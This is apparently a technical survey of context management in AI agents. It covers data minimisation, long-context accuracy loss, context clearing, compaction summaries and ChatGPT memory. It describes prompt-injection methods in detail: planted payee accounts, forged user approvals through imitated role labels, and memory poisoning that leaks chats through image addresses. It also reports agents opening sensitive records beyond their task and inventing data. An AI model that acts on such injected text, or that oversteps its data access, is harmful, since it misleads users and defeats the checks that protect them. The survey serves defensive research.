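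Suppose the landlord's email asks for the usual rent "less the repair we discussed". The details are in one of the forty emails about the broken boiler, which the minimiser left out because the task was to pay the rent. The assistant can pay the full amount, guess the deduction, search the inbox or ask the user. Only searching or asking can establish the right amount, and searching gives the assistant access to the emails the minimiser withheld.

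Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GapLeak*, tested web agents in this position. Each agent had to complete an online form, such as a product return or a medical intake form, from a summary that lacked one required fact. The fact was in more sensitive records that the agent could open but that the user hadn't provided for the task. The website also had optional fields, with text suggesting that extra details would be helpful, but it contained no injected instructions.

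Across three agent frameworks, the agents opened sensitive records on every type of task. Successful submissions averaged 36.2% on a score based on how many categories of private data they revealed and how sensitive those categories were. They also revealed an average of 38.6% of the available details about other people, such as relatives and travelling companions. In the job application, three of the six models tested in the main framework invented an email address in every run. The invented address disclosed nothing but made the application invalid, and an invented rent deduction would be harder to notice.

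Cheong and colleagues conclude that data minimisation is necessary but not sufficient. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because the agents had a short summary and could still open everything else. AirGapAgent's conversational model can't access the full data, so it couldn't have searched the records, though it might still have invented an answer. The result mainly supports enforcing minimisation in the harness. Telling the agents which sources to use and to leave other fields blank reduced disclosure in most scenarios, but it also lowered their average success rate from 52.8% to 29.8%.

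Developers and users have several ways to deal with a missing fact, and each has a cost.

It helps to give the agent complete material at the start. With a complete summary and an ordinary website, agents succeeded in 83.3% of runs, and none of the failures involved a disclosure. But users can't predict every field a website will request, and a hostile website can always request more.

Cheong and colleagues had a separate model compare each form with the user's summary just before submission and clear any optional field that the summary didn't support. In a test with three models, the disclosure score fell from 32.4% to 1.2%, and the success rate stayed at 65.0%. The checker never clears required fields, though, so a hostile website could exploit this by making sensitive fields required. *ToolMinimize* (2026) also checks data before it is sent, by auditing and rewriting tool calls.

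The agent could start with almost no facts and request each one when it needs it. Facts it never requests would stay out of the context. But the third party's messages would then influence the requests, so whatever approves them should judge them by the user's task and ignore the third party's reasons. Chrome's gate for new websites is similar in that it doesn't read web content directly.

AirGapAgent asks the user when a third party requests something outside the selected data. This also works when a task changes midway, because the user can approve the new purpose and the minimiser can run again. Anything the agent received for the old purpose stays in its context unless the harness removes it. Staab and colleagues found that asking when uncertain can increase the number of authorised tasks an agent completes, but also makes more work for the user.

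Cheong and colleagues argue that asking the user for approval just before submission is too late, because the agent has already read the sensitive records and the user sees a form that looks finished. The rent assistant should therefore ask before it opens the boiler emails, when the user can still type in the agreed deduction instead.

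## Chroma's long-input tests: how surplus text lowers accuracy

AirGapAgent keeps text out of the context to protect secrets. Surplus text, such as the forty boiler emails, can also do harm when no secrets or attackers are involved, because models tend to answer less accurately when a lot of other text surrounds the part they need.

### Eighteen models and a growing pile of text

Chroma sells retrieval software, which finds relevant passages and passes them to a model. In the main experiment of Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), researchers placed a sentence answering a question inside a long text, then lengthened the text without changing the question or the answer. They tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, with eight text lengths and eleven positions for the answer.

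Models often score almost perfectly on the usual version of this test, where the question and the answer share words. Chroma made the test harder in several ways.

| What Chroma varied | How | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity between question and answer | Eight answers per topic, from close to loosely related wording | Accuracy fell faster with length when the wording was less similar |
| Distractors | One or four sentences that resembled the answer but were wrong | One lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the effect grew with length |
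| Similarity between the answer and the surrounding text | An answer about writing placed among essays or research papers, and likewise for an answer about search software | In the essays, models did worse when the answer blended in; in the papers, it made little difference |
| Order of the surrounding sentences | Original or shuffled | Models did better with shuffled text |

Accuracy fell as inputs got longer in every experiment, but Chroma shows most of the losses in charts and gives few exact figures. The results are so better evidence that the loss is widespread than of how large it is. Chroma also doesn't explain the shuffled-text result, which surprised the researchers.

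A more realistic test used 306 questions about a user's past chats. Models received either the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did significantly better with the short version. Letting models reason before answering improved results with both versions, but they still did better with the short one.

The models also failed in different ways. Claude models often declined to answer, and in one case Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly answered that two dates were missing from the history. In the distractor test, GPT models most often gave a confident wrong answer. Two models with the same accuracy can therefore carry different risks. A refusal from the rent assistant takes a minute of the user's time, while a confident wrong amount costs money.

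Chroma has a commercial interest in these results, since they favour sending a model a few selected passages. Hong, Troynikov and Huber, who wrote the study, include the company's chief executive and a cofounder. They published their code, so others can check the results. The 300-token version was made with human labels and manual corrections, whereas real retrieval software would sometimes select the wrong passages. The gap between the two versions is therefore closer to the largest improvement such software could bring than to the usual one.

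### What newer measurements show

In its main test, Chroma found no notable difference in accuracy between the eleven positions where it placed the relevant information. Research from 2023, by contrast, had found that models overlook information in the middle of a long input.

Longer inputs still commonly lowered accuracy in 2026. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 26 models on inputs of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median drop in accuracy from the shorter length to the longer was 10.4 percentage points. Three large Llama models lost more than 25 points, and one model lost nothing. Many models also invented more answers about things that weren't in the documents at the longer length. For GLM 4.5 Air, the rate rose from 3.4% to 12.4%.

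In *FronTalk* (2026), a benchmark of coding conversations that can exceed 100,000 tokens, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro maintained their performance relatively well. Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 started well, but their performance dropped sharply in later turns.

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) attributes most of the loss in accuracy to the kind of text added. With neutral filler, four of five small open models stayed between 97% and 100% accurate up to 4,000 tokens, and one did so up to 32,000. Text that competed with the evidence lowered accuracy more. Across 126,473 trials, the share of the model's attention on the evidence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the loss, while length explained 2% to 8%.

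These models had at most three billion parameters, so the result may not hold for large models with inputs of 100,000 tokens or more. But it fits Chroma's finding about distractors. A developer with limited time should probably remove lookalikes first, because last month's rent notice is more likely to mislead the assistant than a long newsletter.

Position and neutral filler therefore seem to matter less than people once feared, and some models handle long inputs well. Similar but wrong text is still a problem. None of these three studies covers the leading closed models of late 2026, so they don't show how much the accuracy loss has shrunk in those models.

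### Requests spread over several messages

The way a conversation develops can also make a context harder to use. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. They ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and summarising.

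Average performance fell from 90% with the whole instruction at once to 65% with the pieces spread out. To find out why, the researchers ran each instruction ten times and calculated two measures from the scores S:

aptitude = 90th percentile of S

unreliability = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S

Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same instruction averaged about 50 points. They tended to guess missing details, propose a complete answer too early and then rely on it when the real details arrived. If a user writes "pay the rent" and mentions the agreed deduction two messages later, the assistant may already have settled on the full €1,150.

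Laban and Hayashi also tested whether repeating the request helped, using four of the tasks.

| How the model received the request | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete, in one message | 86.8% | 93.0% |
| All the pieces listed in one message | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| One piece per message | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| One piece per message, with all earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8% | 65.3% |
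| One piece per message, then a final message repeating all of them | 66.5% | 76.6% |

The most useful comparison is between the second and last rows. In both, the model has every piece in one message before its final attempt, but in the last row the context also contains the earlier conversation. Accuracy is 14 to 18 points lower in the last row, probably in large part because of the model's own earlier attempts. A user whose conversation has gone wrong should therefore start a new one instead of repeating the request in the old one.

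The simulated user was artificial, since few people reveal exactly one detail at a time. However, in a smaller test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable even when the request came in two pieces. The models are also from mid-2025 or earlier. In *FronTalk*, limiting the context could improve Claude 4 Sonnet's results in long conversations, but they remained well below its results on single requests, so a shorter context alone evidently doesn't solve the problem.

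### Errors the agent feeds back to itself

An agent's own notes can keep a mistake going for much longer. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on that model family, describes an agent that the independent developer Joel Zhang built to play the video game Pokémon Blue. The harness recorded the agent's actions, replaced them with a summary every 100 turns, and kept a list of goals.

In the game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In a later remake, he wants a special tea that doesn't exist in the original. Gemini 2.5 Pro confused the two versions and spent many hours looking for the tea or trying to give it to the guard.

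That error came from the model's training, but the harness could make such errors last. Google calls it "context poisoning" when false information about the game gets into the goals and summaries. The agent then reads its own mistake at every step, and correcting it can take a very long time. Every 25 turns, a second instance of Gemini reviewed the same context for errors, but it didn't reliably clear them, and it caused some of the agent's fixations.

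In a second run, the developer told the model to ignore what it knew about the game. This prevented several errors but may also have kept the model from using helpful knowledge. The case illustrates how a false belief can persist, but Google gives no error rates that would indicate how often this happens.

Failed attempts can also affect what an agent does next. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, gave four open-weight models hard questions that required many searches. The agents often gave up, or gave a wrong answer they had described as uncertain, long before their context was full. On BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, this happened in 53.4% of runs with Qwen3.5 and 58.2% with GLM-4.7.

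Among runs of similar length, those with more failed steps were generally more likely to end this way. Hard questions would also produce this pattern, but early endings were common even when a model failed questions it usually answered correctly. Telling the agents to keep searching lowered both rates by only 0.4 points, and changing what was in the context worked better.

### Removing text during a session

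A harness can clear old tool results, move part of the work to a fresh context, or restart the whole task. Anthropic released a tool for the first of these in September 2025. Anthropic's *Context editing*, the tool's documentation, describes the following procedure and defaults:

1. Before the model reads the context, software counts its tokens. If there are more than 100,000, clearing begins.
2. The software selects the oldest tool results. It keeps the three most recent ones and any from tools that the developer has exempted.
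3. If the developer has set a minimum amount to clear and the selection falls short of it, the software leaves everything in place.
4. Otherwise, it replaces each selected result with a short note that the result was removed. The model's original tool call stays, so the model can still see what it requested.

The developer's copy of the session remains complete. Anthropic also offers a memory tool that lets the model save notes in files outside the context. When a developer uses this tool together with clearing, the model receives a warning before clearing starts, so it can save what it needs.

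To use a sub-agent, the main agent writes a description of a smaller task. The harness starts another agent with only that description and the necessary tools, then returns only its findings to the main agent. This keeps failed searches and long documents out of the main context, but the harness still has to treat the findings as outside data, as multi-CaMeL does.

To restart, the harness collects everything the user has asked for into one message and opens an empty context. Copying the user's own messages is safer than having the model describe what the user wants, since the description could include the wrong guess that made the restart necessary.

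Xia and colleagues compared several ways of managing the context. The table gives averages over their three benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen3.5: accuracy | Qwen3.5: tool calls | GLM-4.7: accuracy | GLM-4.7: tool calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing removed | 54.4% | 16.3 | 51.8% | 20.3 |
| All results but the last cleared at a set length | 60.3% | 27.2 | 59.5% | 30.7 |
| Only the latest three turns keep their results | 60.1% | 31.2 | 59.9% | 34.9 |
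| Sub-agents | 64.9% | 43.7 | 57.5% | 45.2 |

Sub-agents worked best for Qwen3.5, but they helped GLM-4.7 less than clearing did. Xia and colleagues attribute this to GLM-4.7 being the weaker agent.

Some of the improvement came from extra tool calls, which every method made. The researchers also ran the unmodified agent several times, discarded runs that ended in doubt, and took a majority vote among the rest. With the same number of tool calls, this matched or beat the best of these methods on one benchmark. Managing the context still worked better on the other two, where agents gave up more often.

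Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports larger gains from the company's internal tests. Clearing improved performance on a set of search tasks by 29%, or by 39% when combined with the memory tool. In a 100-turn web search test, clearing cut token use by 84% and let agents finish work that would otherwise have failed when the context window filled up. The announcement doesn't give the underlying scores or the number of tasks, so outsiders can't judge how reliable these percentages are.

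### A token budget for 100 steps

Suppose the rent assistant makes 100 tool calls to sort a year of household bills, then writes an answer. The instructions, tool descriptions and request take 5,000 tokens. Each call adds 300 tokens written by the model and a 2,500-token result.

If the harness removes nothing, the final context contains:

5,000 + 100 × (300 + 2,500) = 285,000 tokens

A model with a 200,000-token limit would run out of room after 70 tool results. The model processes many more tokens in total than the final context contains, because it rereads the whole context at each step. The table compares this with two other designs. In the second, once the context exceeds 100,000 tokens, the harness keeps the latest three results and replaces each of the others with a 20-token note. In the third, ten sub-agents each start with 5,000 tokens and make ten tool calls, and the main agent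 uses 800 tokens for each task description and report.

| Design | Largest context | Tokens read in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing removed | 285,000 | 14.6 million |
| Clearing above 100,000 | 99,480 | 5.9 million |
| Ten sub-agents | 33,000 | 2.2 million |

Clearing reduces the total by about 60%. Longer tool results would increase the saving, which may partly explain Anthropic's higher figure. The financial saving would probably be smaller, because providers can charge less for text that hasn't changed since the last call. Each of the three clearings in the example changes the earlier text, so the harness has to pay to store it again. The sub-agent figure is also optimistic because it assumes no extra searches. In Xia and colleagues' tests, agents made more than twice as many tool calls with sub-agents.

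In this budget, the context just after the third clearing contains about 26,000 tokens written by the model and only 7,500 tokens of tool results. If the model misread a bill at step 10, its wrong conclusion remains in the context after the bill that could correct it has been cleared. Clearing tool results therefore does little against the kind of error that trapped the Pokémon agent, and could make it worse.

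### When the agent needs a cleared fact

Clearing by age is based on the assumption that older results matter less. But the assistant might read the landlord's email about the repair deduction at step 10 and pay the rent at step 90, after the email has been cleared. The assistant can still see that it opened the email, so it can reopen it with one more tool call. Repeating a lookup also helps with facts that may have changed, such as the bank balance.

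This works only if the agent realises that it needs the email and the source is still available. A web page may have changed, and a one-time code won't appear twice. In such cases, the developer can exempt the tool's results from clearing, but exempting many tools would fill the context again. A saved note takes less space, but the model may record the wrong amount or leave out a condition. Summarising the whole session can introduce the same kinds of errors on a larger scale.

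In Xia and colleagues' tests, clearing improved average accuracy despite the lost material. But a search agent can usually repeat a search, and the researchers don't know whether their findings about how agents fail apply to work such as software development. Anthropic's documentation advises against using its client-side summarising feature for tasks that depend on precise recall of early details or the exact state of many variables. For a payment, the safest approach is to store the amount, account number and a link to the original email in ordinary software, outside the model's context, and reopen the email before paying.

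## Compaction in Claude Code and Codex: summaries read as the user's own words

Besides introducing errors, compacting a whole session loses provenance. The harness records which words the user typed and which came from an email, but compaction mixes both into a summary written by a model.

Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, put the compaction summary back into the conversation as a user message. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) found that a security tool that mistakes this message for the user's request could permit payments to an account that an attacker had planted in a document. The preprint dates from November 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it.

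### What a compaction keeps

Compaction usually works like this:

1. The harness notices that the context is close to a limit. OpenAI's *Compaction*, a guide for developers, uses a threshold of 200,000 tokens in its example.
2. The harness gives the conversation to a model, along with a compaction prompt that describes what the summary should contain.
3. The model writes the summary.
4. The harness replaces the earlier conversation with the summary and reloads some standing material from disk.

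According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code reloads the system prompt, the main project instructions and the agent's automatic memory in full after a compaction. It also rereads up to five files that the agent had read or edited, but restores only the path of any file over 5,000 tokens. Rules that apply only to certain files go into the summary with everything else, and Claude Code reloads them when the agent next opens a matching file. Until then, the agent may not have the full text of a payment rule stored this way.

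Claude Code's compaction prompts all ask for details such as exact names and numbers. An agent needs these details to continue its work, but asking for them also makes an attacker's account number more likely to end up in the summary.

### Permissions derived from a request

Some security tools, such as Progent, derive an agent's permissions from the user's request. This is called request-derived authorisation. If the user asks the rent assistant to pay €1,150 to a particular account, the tool can permit that payment and block all others, whatever the assistant reads later.

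Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe three steps:

1. A language model reads the request and writes a policy, which is a list of permitted tools and arguments.
2. Ordinary software checks each tool call against the policy and blocks any call that matches no rule.
3. As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes to the policy. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether a change would permit anything new. Changes that only remove permissions take effect automatically, while any others need approval.

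The approval can come from a person or from a setting that accepts or refuses every expansion. On AgentDojo, Progent lowered the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and only 6% of policy updates needed approval.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that a hostile tool result could cause an update that loosens the policy. Fei and colleagues saw this happen when they let updates take effect without confirmation, as Progent's own test scripts do. In 8 of 80 sessions, an update added a payment to the attacker's account before any compaction.

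Progent takes the user's request from a fixed position in the conversation, which normally holds the user's latest message. After compaction, that position may hold a summary instead, and the model that writes the policy then treats the whole summary as the user's request.

Progent normally writes its initial policy once per session, so a later summary can't affect it. But a policy written for one task rarely fits the next. In sessions with two tasks and no attack, agents completed the second task in 7 of 60 sessions with the original policy and in 41 of 60 with a new policy for each request. Fei and colleagues therefore used a new policy for each request, so their results apply to this modified use of Progent, which is closer to what a long session needs.

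### The same summary in two positions

The researchers recorded 1,108 automatic compactions, 100 in Claude Code and 1,008 in Codex. The summary became the latest user message in every one. The Codex total is high partly because they set the limit to 15,000 tokens to make it compact often. They tested only local compaction in Codex, so the result may not hold for compaction on OpenAI's servers. The code of eight other harnesses, including Gemini CLI and Cline, also inserts the summary as a user message.

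The researchers tested whether the position matters using banking tasks from AgentDojo. In one, the user asks about spending in March, and a transaction record contains an instruction to pay the attacker. Progent blocks the payment because the user only asked a question. The researchers then summarised the session, sent a message asking the agent to continue, and examined the new policy.

| What the policy writer received as the user's request | Policy gained a permission | Policy named the attacker's account |
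| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the message asking to continue | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| The user's original request, restated | 5 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| A summary with the injection removed | 9 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| The full summary | 21 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Only the message asking to continue, with the full summary in a tool result | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 |

The full summary widened the policy only when it was in the user's position. A summary without the injection also added permissions in more than half of the cases, but only summaries that contained the injection led to policies that named the attacker.

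In this setup, compaction removed nearly all of Progent's protection. In a larger set of 100 cases, attacks after compaction succeeded in 31 with Progent and 33 without any defence. When the Progent run was repeated, 26 succeeded.

The summaries in these tests came from GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model. Current products did better against the same kind of attack. In 20 live Claude Code sessions running Claude Opus 5.5, 19 summaries kept the attacker's account number, but they described the payment as an instruction the agent had declined. None of the resulting policies included the account.

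### A planted account beside the user's own

An attacker can avoid that kind of warning by writing no instruction at all. Fei and colleagues tested this with a version of the rent task:

1. The user gives the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says.
2. The notice, which the attacker wrote, contains a different account number as plain data.
3. The harness compacts the session.
4. The user asks the agent to pay this month's rent.

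The user has already supplied the right account, so the security tool doesn't need to take one from the notice. But policies derived from the summary permitted payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%), compared with none of the 80 cases where policies were derived from the user's own messages. When the newer GPT-5.5 wrote the policies, the rate fell to 59% for summaries and stayed at zero for the user's messages.

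This can happen even when every statement in the summary is true. The summary can record that the user gave one account and the notice gave another, but the policy writer then reads both as part of the user's request and may permit both.

An agent running GPT-5.4-mini paid the attacker in 33 of 80 episodes under policies derived from the summary. In a small test with live Claude Code sessions, the policy permitted redirecting the rent to the attacker's account in 4 of 5 cases.

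### Why better summaries don't suffice

GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 are good at recognising injected instructions. When they wrote the summaries, they flagged the instruction in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's account. In the rent test, they flagged an account written as plain data in only 30 of 319.

These warnings make the policy less likely to name the attacker's account. Among summaries that kept the account under the products' own prompts, the policy named it in 7 of the 230 cases with a warning and 349 of the 536 without one. Adding a single warning sentence to otherwise unchanged summaries lowered the share of policies that named the account from 61% to 39%.

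The difficulty is knowing when to add a warning, because a real notice of a new account can look exactly like a forged one. Fei and colleagues prove a limit on how well any system can separate the two using only text:

p_L(π) − p_A(π) ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the whole process that turns text into a policy, here the model that writes the summary and the model that writes the policy. It knows nothing about who wrote which words beyond what the text itself reveals.
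- P_L is the probability distribution of everything the process reads when a legitimate source, such as the landlord, wrote the notice. P_A is the distribution when the attacker wrote it.
- p_L(π) is the chance that the policy permits a payment to the account in the notice when the notice is legitimate, and p_A(π) is the chance when it is forged.
- TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. To calculate it, take the difference in probability for each possible text, ignore the signs, add the differences and divide by two. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no texts in common.

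Suppose notices come in only three forms and the rest of the conversation is always the same:

| Form of the notice | Share of the landlord's notices | Share of the attacker's notices | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An account number only | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| An account number and a short explanation | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| An account number and an urgent deadline | 10% | 30% | 20 points |

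The total variation distance is (0.20 + 0 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.20, so a process that accepts 90% of the landlord's notices must accept at least 70% of the attacker's. A rule that rejects only urgent notices achieves this result, and no summary or policy writer can improve on it. If the attacker copies the landlord's notices exactly, the distance falls to zero, and the process accepts the attacker's notices as often as the landlord's.

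A process can satisfy the bound and still stop attacks by rejecting every account that appears in a notice, which makes both probabilities zero. In the rent test, the policies derived from the user's messages had this effect, which did no harm because the user had already given the right account. It would be a problem for a user who wanted the assistant to act on the landlord's new details.

Leaving account numbers out of summaries doesn't solve the problem either. A policy writer can only name an account it hasn't seen by guessing. If the policy has at most ℓ characters and the account number has *h* bits of uncertainty, the chance of a correct guess is at most ℓ² × 2^−*h*. For 2,000 characters and 60 bits, this is about 3.5 in a trillion. In the tests, none of the 918 policies based on summaries that omitted the attacker's identifier named it.

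But a policy can permit a payment without specifying the recipient. Of 410 banking policies based on summaries that had dropped the attacker's account, 78 still allowed the attacker's payment. In a separate test of policies with this gap, the agent reread the poisoned item and completed the attacker's action in 26 of 80 episodes.

Moving the summary into a tool result can have the same effect. The policy writer then sees only the latest message, "pay this month's rent", and not the earlier one that gave the landlord's account. In the rent test, every policy written from that message alone did not restrict who could be paid.

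### Checking the summary against the user's messages

Provenance can also be lost before the model writes the summary. Some harnesses combine the conversation into a single plain text, with written labels marking who wrote each part. An outsider can imitate those labels in a document. In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) tested nine harnesses for this by forging an approval from the user.

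In five harnesses that combine the conversation this way, 87% to 100% of summaries recorded the forged approval as the user's. The other four, including Codex and Gemini CLI, keep each message's role in a separate field that an outsider can't write to. None of their summaries attributed the approval to the user in 15 attempts per harness.

Codex can do well on this test and still have the problem Fei and colleagues found, because it tracks who wrote each message only until the model has written the summary. It then inserts the summary as a user message.

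Once a forged approval is in the summary, the agent may act on it as readily as on a real one. In Dabirsiaghi's tests with one harness, agents ran the attacker's command in 5 of 5 cases when the conversation was about 26,000 tokens long, and in 2 of 5 when it was about 263,000. The rates for a genuine approval were the same. Forged approvals generally survived five rounds of compaction.

Dabirsiaghi recommends escaping any labels that appear in outside text before combining the messages, noting that forged approvals rarely worked without a label. But Choi and colleagues found that models could misread a tool result even when the harness had escaped an outsider's punctuation, so keeping roles in a separate field seems safer.

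He also tested a check that runs after the summary is complete. Software compares each statement the summary attributes to the user with the user's actual messages and with the untrusted text, and removes the attribution if the statement is closer to the untrusted text. The check caught 77% of forged approvals and wrongly affected 2% of legitimate content. A stricter version that required the user's exact words affected 72% to 100% of legitimate content, because summaries usually paraphrase.

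A check that misses nearly a quarter of forgeries is useful but too weak to be the only protection for payments. It also wouldn't help with the planted account in the rent test if the summary correctly attributed that account to the notice.

### An authenticated copy of the user's messages

Fei and colleagues avoid having to judge the summary. In their design, the agent reads the summary, while the security tool reads only what the user wrote. The steps are:

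1. When a user message arrives, the harness gives it a number and an authentication code. Software computes the code from the message, its number, the session and a secret key, so nobody without the key can produce a valid one. Emails and web pages get no code. A developer can also choose to authenticate the output of particular trusted tools.
2. During compaction, trusted software copies the authenticated messages word for word. It then computes another code for the complete list in its original order.
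3. Before the policy writer runs, a gate checks all the codes, the order of the messages and whether any are missing. If everything is correct, the policy writer receives the messages and nothing else from the conversation. If any check fails, the new policy permits no actions at all.

The codes on individual messages stop an attacker from adding a forged request. The check on order stops the attacker from replaying a genuine one, such as last month's request to pay the rent. The check for missing messages stops the attacker from removing a message unnoticed, such as a user's cancellation of a payment.

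An attacker who interferes with the list can still stop the agent from working, but can't choose what the policy permits. This guarantee depends on keeping the secret keys and message counters away from the agent, which takes some care because a coding agent can run commands on the same computer.

The researchers tried eight attacks designed for this gate, each on 76 conversations. In every case, the policy writer received either the user's complete messages or nothing. The checks took less than half a millisecond per request.

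### Forty attacked episodes

The researchers then ran agents on 40 AgentDojo episodes that contained attacks. The table shows how many policies would have permitted the attacker's action, how many attacks succeeded and how many of the user's tasks the agent completed.

| Source of the policy | What the agent read | Permitted the attacker's action | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
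| Summary | Summary as a user message | 24 | 7 | 9 |
| Latest message only | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Gate | Summary as a user message | 5 | 0 | 13 |
| Gate | Summary as a tool result | 6 | 0 | 19 |
| Gate | The user's messages, no summary | 2 | 1 | 26 |
| Original request, no compaction | Whole conversation | 8 | 2 | 27 |

With the gate in place, no attack succeeded while the agent was reading a summary. The one success in the fifth row was an attack that also worked without compaction. Only seven attacks succeeded even in the first row, so the test that produced these zeros had limited power to reveal weaknesses.

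These results alone give little reason to prefer the gate to moving the summary into a tool result, which also stopped every attack and let the agent complete almost as many tasks. The rent test is stronger evidence for the gate. In that test, the user's earlier message contained the landlord's account, which the gate passed to the policy writer. The agent tried to pay the attacker 34 times, and the gate's policies blocked every attempt.

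Agents completed more tasks without a summary, probably because AgentDojo tasks are short and rereading a few emails takes little effort. In a session with hundreds of steps, an agent without a summary would have to repeat much more work.

The gate doesn't help when the user leaves a detail to a document. If the user writes "pay the account in the landlord's email", the account number isn't in any authenticated message. The security tool can refuse the payment, ask the user, or accept the number from the email. If it accepts the number, the bound on text-only systems applies again. In a version of the rent test where the user asked the agent to do what the notice requested, the policies GPT-5.5 wrote from the user's own messages permitted the attacker's account in 8 of 80 cases.

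To do better, the tool would have to authenticate the source of the number. For example, a bank could provide a signed list of saved payees, which the gate could treat as a trusted tool result. An email would still be unverified unless the landlord had a reliable way to sign it. The gate also treats anything the user pastes into a message as the user's own words, including an account number copied from a forged notice.

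### OpenAI's change to Codex

Codex has its own model-based reviewer, which OpenAI calls Auto-review and Fei and colleagues call Guardian. According to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, it judges actions that would take Codex outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it can work freely. The reviewer considers what the user wants and can approve a risky action if the user explicitly requested it. In OpenAI's tests, it rejected 99.3% of artificial prompt-injection cases involving malicious code, stolen secrets or uploads to outside sites, but Trębacz and colleagues warn that it doesn't guarantee security.

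The reviewer takes the user's wishes into account, so mistaking a summary for the user's words can affect its decision. Fei and colleagues cite an August 2026 report in which a Codex user described this happening without an attacker. A summary had presented the assistant's own plan as authorised by the user.

On 31 August, OpenAI adopted a change that preserves the reviewer's evidence across compactions. A further change on 15 October labels summaries as the assistant's text when the reviewer reads them. Both changes came before the preprint, so they weren't a response to it.

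Fei and colleagues compared versions of the reviewer from before and after the October change. With ordinary summaries, both versions approved the attacker's payment in 2 of 33 cases where the user had told the agent to follow a landlord's notice, and in none of 18 other cases. The researchers then edited the saved session so that the summary presented the payment as the user's unfinished request. The older version approved it in 5 of 33 cases and the newer one in none. The change therefore fixed a weakness, but the older version had already rejected most of these payments.

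To compare this approach with their gate, the researchers built a filter that keeps all user messages except those marked as summaries. When everything stayed inside one running program, the filter and the gate gave the policy writer the same text in all 40 episodes. The filter failed when an attacker could get the agent to edit a saved session or memory file, because it accepted copied user messages from that file. A harness that stores the user's messages where the agent can't change them could safely use the simpler filter, without authentication codes.

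According to its documentation, OpenClaw instead quotes summaries as earlier context, separate from the current request. The forum thread *Experimental Context Management / Compaction in Codex* describes an experimental Codex mode, off by default, that saves notes and lets the agent look up older parts of the conversation. The agent then relies less on repeated summaries, but the harness still has to record where the information in each note came from.

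## ChatGPT's memory: injected text that lasts across sessions

A compaction summary normally lasts only as long as its session, but a memory note stays in storage afterwards. If ChatGPT saves a sentence from a web page as a note, that sentence can affect conversations months later. Planting such a note is called memory poisoning. An attacker has to get the note into storage only once, whereas an ordinary injection must be put into the context again each time.

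OpenAI introduced memory in ChatGPT in February 2024 and extended it to free and most paid accounts that September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). The security researcher Johann Rehberger soon found that outsiders could write to it. His blog post *ChatGPT*, on Embrace The Red, examines three routes: connected apps, uploaded documents and browsing. Schneier on Security's *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* (2024) reports that his planted notes included claims that the user was 102 years old and lived in the Matrix.

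Rehberger reported this in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. In June he sent a more serious demonstration, described in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. In it, a user of the macOS app asked ChatGPT about an untrusted web page. Text on the page made ChatGPT save an instruction to leak the conversation through image addresses, as EchoLeak later did. ChatGPT read that instruction in every new conversation, so the leak continued after the user had left the page.

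OpenAI had added a check on image addresses to the web version in December 2023, but the macOS app shipped without it. The September 2024 fix closed the leak in the app but didn't stop web pages from writing to memory. Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance* shows that a planted note could also make ChatGPT stop working in every chat until the user deleted the note.

Since then, assistants have gained access to more sources of text. Nelson, in *ChatGPT's memory feature supercharges prompt injection*, reports that the security company Radware made injections last longer and spread further by combining ChatGPT's memory with its connectors, which link it to email and other services. Developers have also made some attacks harder. Microsoft (2026) says that several behaviours people had reported in Copilot no longer work. Users can usually view and delete saved notes, but this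 helps only if they check them.

### How a note is written and how it returns

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four events that can cause a write:

- **An explicit request.** Text in the context tells the agent to remember something. Developers intend this for users, but a web page can make the same request.
- **A standing policy.** The system prompt tells the agent to save relevant information, and the model judges what is relevant.
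- **Compaction.** The session ends or reaches a size limit, and a model condenses it into stored notes.
- **A completed task.** The agent writes down the steps it took as a procedure to reuse, often called a skill.

Harnesses keep the notes in a file or database outside the conversation, but differ in how they bring them back. Hermes, an open-source agent, copies its saved notes into the system prompt at the start of each session, so a stranger's sentence saved in the notes can reappear in the position reserved for the developer's instructions. OpenClaw retrieves notes only when the agent calls a search tool. Fei and colleagues mention a third arrangement, in which the agent can edit a project file that the harness loads as a user message.

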